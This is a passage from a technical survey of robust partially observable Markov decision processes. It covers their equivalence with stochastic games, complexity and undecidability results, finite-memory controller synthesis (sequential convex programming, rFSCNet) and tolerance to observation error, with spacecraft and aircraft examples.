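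Their game is finite because nature chooses only among the corners of each polytope, and it can produce any other distribution in the set by randomising over them. Each step becomes two turns, so a discount factor of 0.81 per step becomes 0.9 per turn. Rewards now arrive on nature's turns, which multiplies all values by 0.9. Latha and colleagues also translate games back into robust POMDPs, as *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) does for logical goals such as reaching a target.

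Latha and colleagues define the value as the most the agent can guarantee when nature responds to the agent's policy. They show that an algorithm can approximate this value to any precision by ignoring rewards after enough steps. Their equivalence theorem concerns this value and doesn't establish whether it stays the same if nature commits first.

The cut-off also answers that question, given the finite-horizon theorem. Let g be the largest one-step reward in absolute value. For any pair of policies, ignoring all rewards after the first N steps changes the expected total by at most

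ε = γᴺ g / (1 − γ).

The most that the agent can guarantee in the infinite problem is therefore within ε of the most it can guarantee in the N-step problem. The same is true of the lowest limit that nature can impose. These two values are equal in the N-step problem by the finite-horizon theorem, which covers discounted rewards if the state includes the step number. In the infinite problem they therefore differ by at most 2ε, and since ε shrinks to zero as N grows, they must be equal. With γ = 0.9 and g = 1, ε is below 0.0003 when N = 100. This argument, which is not in the 2024 paper, also works for static uncertainty.

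A full equilibrium also requires each player to have a policy that attains the common value. The agent has one because its policies form a compact set and the expected reward is continuous in them. Nature may not have one under static uncertainty, because it may need to randomise over infinitely many models and the framework allows only finitely many.

### Turning uncertain observations into uncertain transitions

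The framework assumes that each state produces a fixed observation, which seems to exclude an unreliable alarm. Bovy and colleagues show that this is no real restriction, because the latest observation can be part of the state. If P(s′,o | s,a) is the uncertain joint probability of the next state and observation, the enlarged model has states (s,o) and transition probabilities

T( (s′,o′) | (s,o), a ) = P(s′,o′ | s,a).

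The reward does not depend on the observation, and the agent observes the second part of the state exactly. The machine then has four states: worn with an alarm, worn with silence, sound with an alarm, and sound with silence. Inspecting a worn machine leads to "worn with an alarm" with probability p and to "worn with silence" with probability 1 − p.

This conversion may not preserve rectangularity. The same p now governs inspections from two states, "worn with an alarm" and "worn with silence", so the enlarged set is no longer (s,a)-rectangular. The framework can still represent this set because several transitions can share a variable. But if a modeller gives each enlarged state its own interval to use an (s,a)-rectangular method, the alarm's accuracy may then depend on the previous reading.

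Under dynamic uncertainty, this adds nothing if nature sees the readings, because nature could already change p after each one. It does matter under static uncertainty. Suppose the machine starts in one of the "silence" states. The first inspection then uses the "after silence" probabilities, and if it gives an alarm, the second uses the "after an alarm" probabilities. Nature can set these to different values even if it must keep them fixed, so the belief after an alarm and then a silence can again be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.79.

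### Comparing earlier methods

Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier solution methods. Osogami, Saghafian, and Nakao and colleagues each proposed one. A fourth, by Chamie and Mostafa, selects robust actions under model uncertainty. The other two, by Suilen and colleagues in 2020 and Cubuktepe and colleagues in 2021, use optimisation to compute policies with limited memory.

| Assumptions about nature | Methods that make them |
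|---|---|
| Zero stickiness, and the agent moves first | Osogami (2015), Saghafian (2018), Nakao and colleagues (2021), Chamie and Mostafa (2018) |
| Full stickiness, and nature moves first | Suilen and colleagues (2020), Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) |

For a given uncertainty set, the robust value is lowest with zero stickiness and the agent moving first, and highest with full stickiness and nature moving first. This is because a nature that may change its choices can still repeat them, and a nature that sees the agent's action can ignore it. If the reported worst case is better for a method from the bottom of the table than for one from the top, the reason may be a weaker opponent rather than a better policy. A fair comparison has to evaluate both policies against the same nature.

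Suilen describes zero stickiness as a conservative lower bound. If a policy's guarantee is valid under the assumptions at the top of the table, it still holds if the probabilities turn out to be fixed. A guarantee that assumes fixed probabilities can fail under the assumptions at the top, as the drop from 66⅔ to 62⅔ shows.

The classification doesn't show that the value a method computes is valid under the listed assumptions. Bovy and colleagues note that Saghafian states a problem with full stickiness and nature moving first. But the table describes the equation he solves, whose value can exceed the best value the agent can guarantee. Nakao and colleagues let the agent observe nature's earlier choices, which the framework rules out.

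The loss from assuming too strong a nature is less than 2% in the red and blue example, but it can be much larger. Suppose a pump is known to be of type A, and its probability of a left-hand leak is either 0.2 or 0.8. The agent earns 1 each time it opens the side with the leak. If nature can change the probability before each restart, it can choose between the two values at random, and the agent can guarantee only 0.5 per restart. If the probability is fixed, the agent can toss a coin the first time, see where the leak was, and open that side after the next restart. It then succeeds with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and over many restarts its average approaches 0.8. A method that assumes zero stickiness would assign no value to remembering the earlier leaks.

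The wind in the drone example changes but doesn't respond to the drone's steering, so it is most naturally described by zero stickiness with nature moving first, a combination not in the table. If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular, methods that assume the agent moves first still give the right value. But if one wind speed affects several actions at once, those methods protect the drone against a wind that does respond to its steering.

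## Computational complexity compared with the fully observed case

Bovy and colleagues turn every robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), so a method that solves these games also solves robust POMDPs. Two papers from 2026 also translate the games back into robust POMDPs, which shows that robust POMDPs are no easier than the games. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) covers logical goals, such as reaching a target state. The paper on reward objectives, by Latha and colleagues, covers expected reward and several measures of risk. Both papers assume dynamic uncertainty and (s,a)-rectangular sets that are polytopes.

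### From a robust POMDP to a game

Nature's moves are the corners of each polytope, and it produces every other distribution in the polytope by randomising over them. For the alarm on a worn machine, nature has two moves, alarm probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, and picking each half the time gives a probability of 0.8.

A complication arises if nature does not see the state either. In a standard POSG, a player who cannot tell two states apart must use the same mixture of moves in both. But nature in a robust POMDP sets one alarm probability for a worn machine and another for a sound one, even if it cannot see the machine's condition. Latha and colleagues therefore replace each of nature's turns with a series of turns, in which nature picks one corner for a worn machine and one for a sound machine. The game uses only the choice for the true condition. The series always has the same length, so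 the agent learns nothing from it. With discounted rewards, the extra turns would distort the result, so nature makes all its choices in a single move.

### From a game to a robust POMDP

The reverse translation, from a game to a robust POMDP, is harder because nature sometimes has more information in a game. Suppose the agent sends a parcel, chance puts it on a truck or a ship, and nature sees which one before deciding how to delay it. In a robust POMDP, nature would choose the probabilities when the agent sends the parcel, before knowing whether it went by truck or ship.

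Adding waiting states solves this. Sending the parcel leads to "parcel on a truck" or "parcel on a ship" with known probabilities. In a waiting state, the agent can only wait. Nature observes the waiting state and chooses a distribution from a polytope whose corners are the results of its possible moves in the game. Everywhere else, the uncertainty set contains a single distribution. The waiting state replaces nature's turn in the game, so rewards arrive at the same times as before.

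In the game, a reward may also depend on nature's move, but in the robust POMDP it can depend only on the states and the agent's action. In the reward paper, the next state therefore includes a hidden record of nature's move. The two translations then preserve the whole probability distribution of the reward, apart from a constant factor.

Hardness results for games therefore also apply to robust POMDPs. This matters most when the state is visible, because problems with hidden states are already hard to solve when the model is known.

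### The complexity classes

Complexity theory deals with yes-or-no questions, so the two papers on equivalence ask whether the robust value reaches a threshold c. The strict question is whether the value is above c, and the non-strict question is whether it is at least c. The answers fall into these classes:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. In linear time, the number of steps is proportional to the length.
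- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For problems in coNP, every "no" has such a proof. A problem in NP ∩ coNP has both.
- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, although it may need exponential time.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time.
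- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. EXPTIME-complete problems are provably outside P, and most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are also outside P. An "SSG-hard" problem is at least as difficult as solving simple stochastic games, which the section on visible states below describes.

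### Expected reward

The table compares the four models. Its finite-horizon entries are for problems with no more steps than states.

| Expected reward | MDP | Robust MDP | POMDP | Robust POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total, finite horizon | P | P | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-hard, decidable |
| Discounted, infinite horizon | P | NP ∩ coNP, SSG-hard | Value approximable, strict question undecidable | Value approximable, strict question undecidable |
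| Long-run average | P | NP ∩ coNP, SSG-hard | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Total, infinite horizon | P | SSG-hard | Undecidable | Undecidable |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) gives the results for ordinary POMDPs with a finite horizon, and *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) gives those for the other cases. An ordinary POMDP is a robust POMDP with only one possible model, so the hardness results also apply to robust POMDPs.

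Most of the difficulty therefore comes from the hidden state. With an infinite horizon, adding an uncertainty set to a POMDP does not worsen its entry in the table. When the state is fully observed, however, adding one moves problems from P to a class with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

### Why robust MDPs are probably harder than MDPs

In a simple stochastic game, a token moves around a finite graph. One player chooses the next position at some positions, an opponent chooses it at others, and the move is random at the rest. The problem is to decide whether the first player can reach a target with probability above ½. Condon showed in 1992 that this problem lies in NP ∩ coNP, but no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Latha and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs with discounted, average or total reward would also solve simple stochastic games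 in polynomial time. They believe these are the first lower bounds for robust MDPs of this kind.

For discounted and average reward, the problem lies in NP ∩ coNP because both yes and no answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. To prove that the value reaches the threshold, one can give a memoryless policy for the agent. Finding nature's best response to this policy means solving an ordinary MDP whose actions are the corners. To prove that the value falls short, one can name a corner for each state and action, which leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP.

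This hardness result applies when γ is part of the input and may be extremely close to 1. For any fixed γ, robust value iteration takes polynomial time, but it needs more rounds as γ approaches 1. Reducing the error to below 1% of its initial value takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. Each further 9 adds one digit to the input but multiplies the number of rounds by about ten, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in γ.

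Ordinary MDPs avoid the problem because linear programming solves them in polynomial time however close γ is to 1. Suilen and colleagues report that, for robust MDPs, the natural counterpart of this linear program is not convex.

### Hidden states over a finite horizon

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that when the state is hidden, it is hard to decide whether an agent can be certain of avoiding all costly actions for N steps, even over a short horizon where N is at most the number of states. An algorithm for an ordinary POMDP can search the tree of possible histories one branch at a time, so it needs little memory even though there are exponentially many branches.

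This method doesn't directly apply to robust POMDPs. Nature has a continuum of choices, and which one is worst depends on how the agent would act in several branches at once. Latha and colleagues show only that the problem is decidable. They treat the players' probabilities after every possible history as unknowns, so the expected reward is a polynomial in these unknowns. The question is then whether the agent can choose its probabilities so that the polynomial reaches c whatever probabilities nature chooses. Alfred Tarski found a general algorithm for questions of this type.

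The algorithm is far too slow for practical use. With two possible observations per step and 20 steps, the agent can face more than a million histories, and it needs a probability for each action after each one. It is still unknown whether polynomial memory is enough for robust POMDPs.

### Total and average reward without a final step

The proof of undecidability uses two-counter machines, which are simple computers that can still carry out any computation. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it eventually halts.

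One can convert a description of the machine into a POMDP with a target state and only one observation, so observations give the agent no information. If the machine halts, some policy reaches the target with probability above 0.9, and if it doesn't, no policy reaches it with probability above 0.1. (Any two fractions between 0 and 1 would work.) If the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the target, the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching it. If the agent instead receives 1 for every step spent in the target, the average reward equals that probability. An algorithm that could decide whether the value is above 0.5 would therefore solve the halting problem.

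The gap between 0.1 and 0.9 also rules out approximating the value for total or average reward, because an estimate guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.3 could be used to decide whether the machine halts.

### Why a discounted value is computable but not comparable

With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as desired by ignoring rewards after a large enough number of steps, but no algorithm can always decide whether the value is above a threshold c.

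These two facts are compatible because the second question requires unlimited precision. Suppose the value over 100 steps is 6.2 and later rewards can change it by at most 0.0003. The true value is then above 6.1. If c is 6.2, a long enough horizon will show whether the true value is above or below c, unless the two are equal. In that case, every interval the algorithm computes contains 6.2, and the algorithm never stops because it has no general way to recognise that the two are equal.

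One example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. Latha and colleagues take the POMDP built from a two-counter machine and give a reward of 1 for entering the target. Suppose α is 0.5. If the machine does not halt, every policy misses the target at least 90% of the time, so the worst half of outcomes are all 0 and the CVaR is 0. If the machine halts, some policy reaches the target more than 90% of the time, so its CVaR is positive. But if the agent needs 1,000 steps to reach the target, a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the reward to less than 10⁻⁴⁵. However many decimal places an algorithm computes, a longer-running machine could produce a positive CVaR too small for the algorithm to distinguish from 0.

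For discounted problems, the time needed to compute a good approximation is a bigger obstacle than the undecidability, because someone choosing a policy rarely needs to know whether its value is exactly 6.2 or slightly higher. It is not known whether the non-strict question, whether the value is at least c, is decidable.

### Measures of risk

The translations preserve the distribution of the total reward, so the equivalence with games holds for any measure that depends only on this distribution. Latha and colleagues consider four such measures: expected value, CVaR, mean-variance (the mean minus a multiple of the variance), and entropic risk, which weights outcomes exponentially. With hidden states, all four are PSPACE-hard but decidable over a finite horizon, and undecidable for total and average reward over an infinite horizon. Their discounted values can be approximated, but it is unknown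 whether the discounted threshold questions are decidable for mean-variance and entropic risk. For robust MDPs with total or average reward, all four measures are SSG-hard.

### Reaching and avoiding states

For some tasks the agent only has to reach a target or avoid a bad state. How hard this is to plan depends on the degree of certainty required:

- A policy succeeds surely if no possible sequence of events leads to failure.
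- It succeeds almost surely if the probability of success is 1 against every nature. If each attempt at a repair works with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, trying until it works is almost sure to succeed, although an endless run of failures is conceivable.
- Success is limit-sure if the agent can bring the probability as close to 1 as it likes. Suppose the maintenance engineer has to declare once and for all whether the machine is worn. She can inspect it many times and go with the majority of the readings. Each reading is wrong with a probability of at most 0.3, so after 101 inspections the chance of a wrong declaration is below 0.001. More inspections reduce it further, but never to zero.
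- The quantitative question is whether the agent can succeed with at least a given probability.

Latha and colleagues combine their equivalence with Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger's 2013 survey of games. A player is "partially sighted" here if it receives observations instead of seeing the state.

| Goal | Robust MDP | Only the agent is partially sighted | Both sides are partially sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
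| Avoid a bad state surely, almost surely or limit-surely | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a target surely | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Reach a target almost surely | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Open |
| Reach a target limit-surely | Linear time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Reach or avoid with at least a given probability | NP ∩ coNP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

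Hidden states again account for most of the difficulty. Suilen and colleagues report that deciding whether a target can be reached almost surely is already EXPTIME-complete in an ordinary POMDP. The answer depends only on which states are possible after each observation, not on how likely they are. An algorithm can therefore track sets of states instead of beliefs, but 20 states already have more than a million non-empty subsets. Adding nature as an opponent leaves the problem in the same complexity class if nature sees the state.

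It is unknown whether any algorithm can decide almost-sure reachability when nature also observes the state only partially. Limiting what nature observes can only help the agent, but it may make the problem harder to analyse because each side must reason about what the other knows. Because robust POMDPs and games are equivalent here, an algorithm for robust POMDPs would also settle the open problem for games.

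If the agent must visit a target infinitely often, the complexity results are the same as for reaching it once, except that robust MDPs take quadratic instead of linear time. If the agent may visit a bad state only finitely often, it is undecidable under partial observability whether a policy can achieve this almost surely.

### The assumptions behind the results

All these results concern the hardest instances of each problem. The POMDPs in the undecidability proofs encode computer programs, and a maintenance or treatment problem may not resemble them. Osogami's algorithm found a robust policy for the Heaven and Hell problem in 24 seconds, although no algorithm can solve every problem of the same type exactly.

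The running times also assume that the input lists every corner of every polytope, so "linear time" means linear in the length of that list, which can be very long. Suppose an action has 20 equally likely outcomes under the nominal model, and nature may at most double each probability. Twenty upper limits describe this set, but it has 184,756 corners, one for each way to choose the ten outcomes whose probabilities nature doubles. An L1 ball that is small enough to keep every probability positive has only 380 corners for the same 20 outcomes.

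In both papers, the players' strategies depend on past observations but not on the agent's own past actions. An agent that picks an action at random cannot later recall which one it picked, unless the observations reveal it. The open entry in the table refers to this version of the problem. A modeller can let the agent remember its last action by including that action in the state and making it observable.

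The equivalence does not cover static uncertainty, under which a random choice between corners differs from their average. The lower bounds for hidden states still hold, because they apply even to POMDPs with a single model, for which static and dynamic uncertainty are the same. The decidability result for finite horizons also extends to static uncertainty, by an argument that is not in the paper. The expected reward is still a polynomial in the agent's probabilities and the unknown model, so Tarski's algorithm applies whenever polynomial inequalities describe the uncertainty set. Cutting off the later rewards then approximates the discounted value, as before.

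Static uncertainty can make a problem easier than it is for POMDPs in general. If the agent sees the state and the true model is one of a finite list, deciding whether the agent can reach a target with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, according to Suilen and colleagues, and it is in P if the list has only two models. For general POMDPs, the same problem is EXPTIME-complete.

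## Controllers with finite memory

The undecidability results above concern agents with unbounded memory. Several solvers avoid the problem by searching only for finite-state controllers, which are policies with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and the latest observation determine the action (or action probabilities) and the next node. These controllers don't compute beliefs, so they don't need the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires while acting.

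### The worst case for a given controller

Once the controller is fixed, only nature has choices left. The hidden state s and the memory node n together form a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between such pairs, and nature picks its transition probabilities from the uncertainty set. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, compute the worst case by robust value iteration on this chain. Their agent minimises a total cost, so for a controller that doesn't randomise the equation is

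V(s,n) = c(s,a) + max over p in U(s,a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′,n′),

where a and n′ are the action and the next node that the controller chooses at node n after the observation that s produces. The evaluation can use the hidden state even though the controller can't see it. This makes the calculation no harder in kind than solving a robust MDP. Only the size grows: a model with 13,552 states and a controller with nine nodes produce 121,968 pairs.

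Suppose the maintenance engineer may now inspect as often as she likes. She repairs the machine once she has heard two more alarms than silences, and runs it once she has heard two more silences than alarms. The controller needs three nodes, one for each lead that alarms can have before she decides. With the uncertain alarm, the worst-case rewards are:

| Lead of alarms over silences | Machine worn | Machine sound |
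|---|---|---|
| −1 | −7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

For example, the value of −5 is the average of −2.5 and −7.5, weighted by the least informative alarm's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, minus the inspection cost of 1. At even odds, the controller guarantees 0, while inspecting once and acting on the result guarantees 1, because the controller's extra inspections cost more than they are worth.

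### One probability under several memory nodes

The equation lets nature choose probabilities separately for each pair of state and node, so the same state and action may have different probabilities at different nodes. This makes no difference in the maintenance example, because the least informative alarm is worst at every node.

Whether nature must use the same probability at every node matters for a type A pump, whose leak is on the left with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose a controller with two nodes opens the left side after one restart and the right side after the next. If the same probability x applies both times, the controller earns x + (1 − x) = 1 in total, whatever x is. If nature can choose separately at each node, it sets x to 0.2 and then to 0.8, and the controller earns only 0.4.

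Galesloot and colleagues prove that the separate choices give a conservative bound, meaning that the true worst case cannot be worse than the computed one. How loose the bound is depends on whether the uncertainty is static or dynamic. If it is dynamic, nature can change the probabilities at every step, and if nature also sees the observations, it can work out which node the controller is in, so the correct value is 0.4. If it is static, the probabilities are fixed and the correct value is 1.

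### Finding a controller by convex optimisation

Evaluating a controller is much easier than finding a good one, which is NP-hard even for policies without memory. In 2020, Suilen and colleagues formulated the search for memoryless policies as an optimisation problem. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues developed a much smaller formulation that also makes memory practical in *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (2021). They treat each pair of state and memory node as a single state, which turns the controller into a memoryless policy on a larger model.

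The method first rewrites the model so that no state has both a choice of actions and uncertain outcomes. Let rₛ be the expected reward from state s onwards and σ(a | s) the probability of action a in state s. The problem is then to

- maximise r at the starting state
- subject to rₛ ≤ Σₐ σ(a | s) [ R(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) rₛ′ ] in states with a choice of actions,
- rₛ ≤ R(s) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) rₛ′ for every P in the uncertainty set, in states with uncertain outcomes,
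- and σ(a | s) = σ(a | t) whenever s and t produce the same observation.

A controller that meets a required reward is enough, so the full problem also includes that threshold.

The uncertain states cause one difficulty, because their constraint has to hold for a continuum of probabilities. Duality replaces it with finitely many linear constraints. For intervals, the idea is easy to see. Probabilities sum to 1, so for any number λ

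Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ = λ + Σᵢ pᵢ(rᵢ − λ).

Minimising each term on the right separately gives a lower bound on the worst case. In the earlier example, the next states were worth 0, 5 and 10, with probability intervals of 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.6. With λ = 5, the bound is 5 + 0.5 × (−5) + 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.5, which equals the worst-case expectation. With λ = 0, the bound is only 3. The optimiser can therefore choose λ along with the other variables, and if the bound satisfies the constraint for one λ, the constraint holds for every P.

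The products of σ and r are harder to remove, because they make the problem nonconvex. Cubuktepe and colleagues approximate each product around the previous solution. If y and z are the two variables and ŷ and ẑ their previous values, they replace yz with

ŷz + ẑy − ŷẑ.

The error is (y − ŷ)(z − ẑ). If y moves from 0.5 to 0.6 and z from 10 to 12, the approximation gives 7 instead of 7.2. The error is small as long as both variables stay near their old values. Each round of the algorithm, known as sequential convex programming, has these steps:

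1. Compute the worst-case reward of the current policy exactly, with a robust evaluation of the Markov chain. Stop if it meets the requirement.
2. If the policy is better than the last accepted one, accept it and allow larger changes in the next round. Otherwise, return to the last accepted policy and allow only smaller changes.
3. Linearise the products around the accepted policy and solve the resulting linear program. Penalty variables keep the program feasible even when the approximation would rule out every solution.

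The search starts from a policy that picks all actions with equal probability. It stops when the permitted change becomes tiny, which takes 24 consecutive rejections from the start with the published settings. The answer is only locally optimal, so a failed search doesn't show that no suitable controller exists. But every round evaluates the policy exactly, so the reported reward is that of the actual policy, not of its linear approximation.

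The method requires the probability of every uncertain transition to have a positive lower bound, so nature can make an outcome rare but can't rule it out. The constraints also treat each pair of state and node separately, which gives nature the same freedom that lowered the pump's value from 1 to 0.4.

### Spacecraft and aircraft

Cubuktepe and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft that can follow any of 36 orbits. Staying in an orbit costs no fuel, but the spacecraft may have to switch to avoid other objects. It knows its position only roughly, and a switch may take it to the wrong orbit. The probabilities of switching correctly and of locating the objects correctly lie between 0.50 and 0.95. The four versions differ in how finely they divide each orbit and in the controller's memory:

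| Points per orbit | Memory nodes | States |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 36,048 |
| 200 | 5 | 349,480 |
| 600 | 1 | 108,000 |
| 600 | 2 | 342,750 |

After 20 minutes of computation, the versions with more memory or a finer division had found better policies than the smallest version. In the runs illustrated in the paper, the memoryless policy switched orbit 17 times, while the policy with five memory nodes switched 4 times. The average path length was 375 steps without memory and 188 with it.

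When policies computed for the nominal model were evaluated under the uncertain one, the probability of a close encounter rose by up to 60 percentage points. Robust planning took roughly ten times as long as nominal planning.

In another test, the goal was to minimise fuel use, with intervals narrowed to between 0.90 and 0.95. The worst-case cost was 178 newton-seconds without memory and 153 with five nodes. On the two finer models, the robust evaluation ran into numerical problems.

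In the aircraft study, a pilot has to avoid an intruder whose position the instruments show only to within 300 feet. The model has 476,009 states. The pilot responds to advice with a probability between 0.70 and 0.90, and the intruder accelerates in a given direction with a probability in one of three intervals: 0.2 to 0.8, 0.3 to 0.7 or 0.4 to 0.6. The algorithm found a locally optimal policy for each interval within minutes. The paper lists their success probabilities as 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76, respectively, but the order is probably reversed, since a policy that guarantees 0.997 for the widest interval must guarantee at least as much for the narrower ones. The policy for the narrowest interval guaranteed only 0.55 when applied to the widest.

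The 2020 method ran out of memory on all of these models except the smallest spacecraft version, where it did slightly better than the new method. Each method found the better policy for one of two coarser aircraft models with 18,718 states.

### Pessimistic iterative planning

Sequential convex programming needs to know the number of memory nodes in advance, and every extra node adds variables to the optimisation. Galesloot and colleagues let a neural network work out what to remember instead. Their framework, pessimistic iterative planning, alternates between planning for one ordinary POMDP from the uncertainty set and replacing it with one that is bad for the resulting controller. They call their implementation rFSCNet. Its steps are:

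1. Start with the POMDP in the middle of the probability intervals.
2. Solve it approximately. The default method, QMDP, works out the cost of each action as if the state became visible one step later, and averages these costs using the belief.
3. Simulate this policy 256 times for up to 200 steps, recording the observations and the chosen actions.
4. Train a recurrent neural network to choose the same actions. The network receives one observation at a time and stores what it needs from the past in a vector of 16 numbers.
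5. Group similar vectors into at most nine clusters, for instance with the standard algorithm k-means++. Each cluster becomes a memory node. Running the network once from each node for every observation gives the next node and the action probabilities.
6. Evaluate this controller robustly on the Markov chain, and keep it if it is the best so far.
7. Use its worst-case values to select a new POMDP with a linear program, then return to step 2.

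The process stops after 50 rounds at the latest.

In step 7, nature must choose one distribution for each state and action and use it at every controller node. The linear program picks the distribution with the highest future cost, summed over all nodes. The sum weights all nodes equally, regardless of how often the controller visits them. The selected model may therefore not be the worst fixed model, and Galesloot and colleagues describe the step as a heuristic.

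The framework is expected to converge to a local optimum if every new controller improves on the last and every new POMDP is the worst case for that controller. rFSCNet guarantees neither condition. The first may fail when the best policy has to randomise. For example, if the current model of a single restart of the type A pump puts the leak on the left with probability 0.2, the best policy opens the right side. Nature then switches to 0.8, the next policy opens the left side, nature returns to 0.2, and so on. Each of these policies guarantees only 0.2, while a coin toss guarantees 0.5. rFSCNet keeps training the same network in each round, and the network can randomise, so it may arrive at a useful mixture, but nothing ensures that it will.

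### How the controllers performed

Galesloot and colleagues tested rFSCNet on a smaller aircraft problem and three grid worlds. In Avoid, the agent must keep away from patrols. In Evade, it must reach a destination without being caught by a faster opponent, and in Intercept, it must meet another robot before that robot leaves the grid. Every action adds a penalty of 1, and a crash or similar failure adds another 100. The uncertain probabilities lie between 0.6 and 0.8 in the aircraft problem. In the grid worlds, the probability that a move covers several squares instead of one lies between 0.1 and 0.4.

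The table gives worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. The controllers' figures are medians over 20 runs and come from the 2024 version of the paper, which later appeared at the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence as *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs*.

| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 13,552 | 10,225 | 4,261 | 4,802 |
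| Optimal cost if the state were visible | 94.24 | 18.05 | 31.19 | 16.99 |
| rFSCNet with k-means++ | 103.30 | 18.51 | 37.61 | 56.20 |
| rFSCNet with a second network for clustering | 102.95 | 20.19 | 37.96 | 79.71 |
| Same as the row above, but always trained on the middle model | 105.91 | 18.83 | 36.64 | 110.47 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the training model changes from round to round, so comparing them shows the effect of choosing models pessimistically. This choice lowers the cost in Aircraft and Intercept but raises it slightly in Avoid and Evade. In Evade, planning for a nominal model is apparently robust enough already.

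Other baselines trained on a random model, on a new random model in each round, or on the lower or upper ends of the intervals. In Aircraft and Intercept, rFSCNet's median was better than at least three quarters of the runs of every baseline. In Avoid, training on the upper ends did slightly better than rFSCNet, while the remaining baselines in that comparison did very badly. A fixed training model can work well if it resembles the worst case, but it isn't known in advance which model does.

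When sequential convex programming used nine memory nodes instead of three, the cost it guaranteed rose from 116.03 to 116.58 in Aircraft and from 37.97 to 39.78 in Evade. It beat rFSCNet in Intercept with three nodes, but did worse than rFSCNet on all four problems with nine. A nine-node controller can behave like a three-node one by leaving six nodes unused, so extra memory can't make the best possible controller worse. The optimisation must be reaching worse local optima. rFSCNet's results hardly changed as the permitted number of nodes rose from 3 to 16.

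The comparison includes only one run of sequential convex programming per setting, and a different initial policy might lead to a better result. Sequential convex programming was also faster than rFSCNet. In Aircraft, it took 1,134 seconds with three nodes, while rFSCNet averaged 10,563 seconds in its slowest configuration. rFSCNet spends most of its time on the robust evaluation.

Another weakness appears in Intercept, where the agent has to locate the other robot to catch it. QMDP gathers information poorly because it assumes that the state will soon be visible, and the network inherits this flaw by imitating QMDP. Replacing QMDP with a method that takes the next observation into account made little difference.

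### What the evaluation guarantees

The robust evaluation gives an upper bound on the controller's expected cost that holds for every model in the uncertainty set. The bound is valid no matter how the controller was found, so errors in training or clustering can make the controller worse but can't invalidate the bound.

It doesn't show that the controller is close to optimal. A partial check is to compare the controller's cost with the optimal cost when the state is visible, which is a lower bound because hiding the state can't help the agent. In Avoid, the best of the 20 runs with k-means++ reached 18.16, which is within 1% of the optimum. In Aircraft, the best controller in any configuration cost 101.88, so the optimum lies between 94.24 and 101.88. In Intercept, the best run with k-means++ cost 34.95, more than twice the lower bound of 16.99. We can't tell from the bound how much of that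 gap a better controller could close, because some of it may be unavoidable when the state is hidden.

More recently, *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) uses gradient methods for finite sets of models.

### How much observation error a policy can tolerate

These solvers need an uncertainty set to start from, but an engineer may have a policy and no reliable estimate of the sensor's errors. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, therefore reverse the question. They fix the policy and a maximum acceptable loss Δ, and look for the largest δ such that

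V(O₀) − V(O′) ≤ Δ

for every observation function O′ whose probabilities each differ from those of the nominal function O₀ by at most δ. The transition probabilities stay fixed. The policy can be any finite-state controller, including one that an engineer wrote by hand.

In the maintenance example, one plan is to inspect once, then repair after an alarm and run after silence. At even odds, its nominal value is 2. If both error rates of the alarm rise by δ, the value falls to 2 − 10δ. An engineer who needs a value of at least 1 can therefore tolerate δ up to 0.1, which matches the intervals used throughout for the uncertain alarm.

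Observations that are impossible under the nominal model must remain impossible, because the controller has no instructions for them. The result therefore does not cover a broken sensor that produces a new kind of reading.

Kraske and colleagues consider a sticky version of the problem, where uncertainty is static, and a non-sticky version, where it is dynamic. The non-sticky tolerance is never larger than the sticky tolerance, so an engineer can use it as a safe estimate of the sticky tolerance.

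Their algorithm, Robust Interval Search, works because increasing δ never raises the worst-case value. It tests the midpoint of the range of possible tolerances, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. Narrowing the range from 1 to below 10⁻⁷ takes 24 halvings. Each test requires computing the policy's worst-case value for one δ, which is much harder in one version than in the other.

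For the non-sticky version, nature provably gains nothing from knowing the whole history if it knows the controller's current memory node. Finding the worst case is then a robust evaluation of a Markov chain, much like the one for rFSCNet. In each step, the state first changes with known probabilities, and then nature chooses the observation probabilities. Combining these into one step could let nature change the state transitions as well. The whole search takes polynomial time for discounted rewards.

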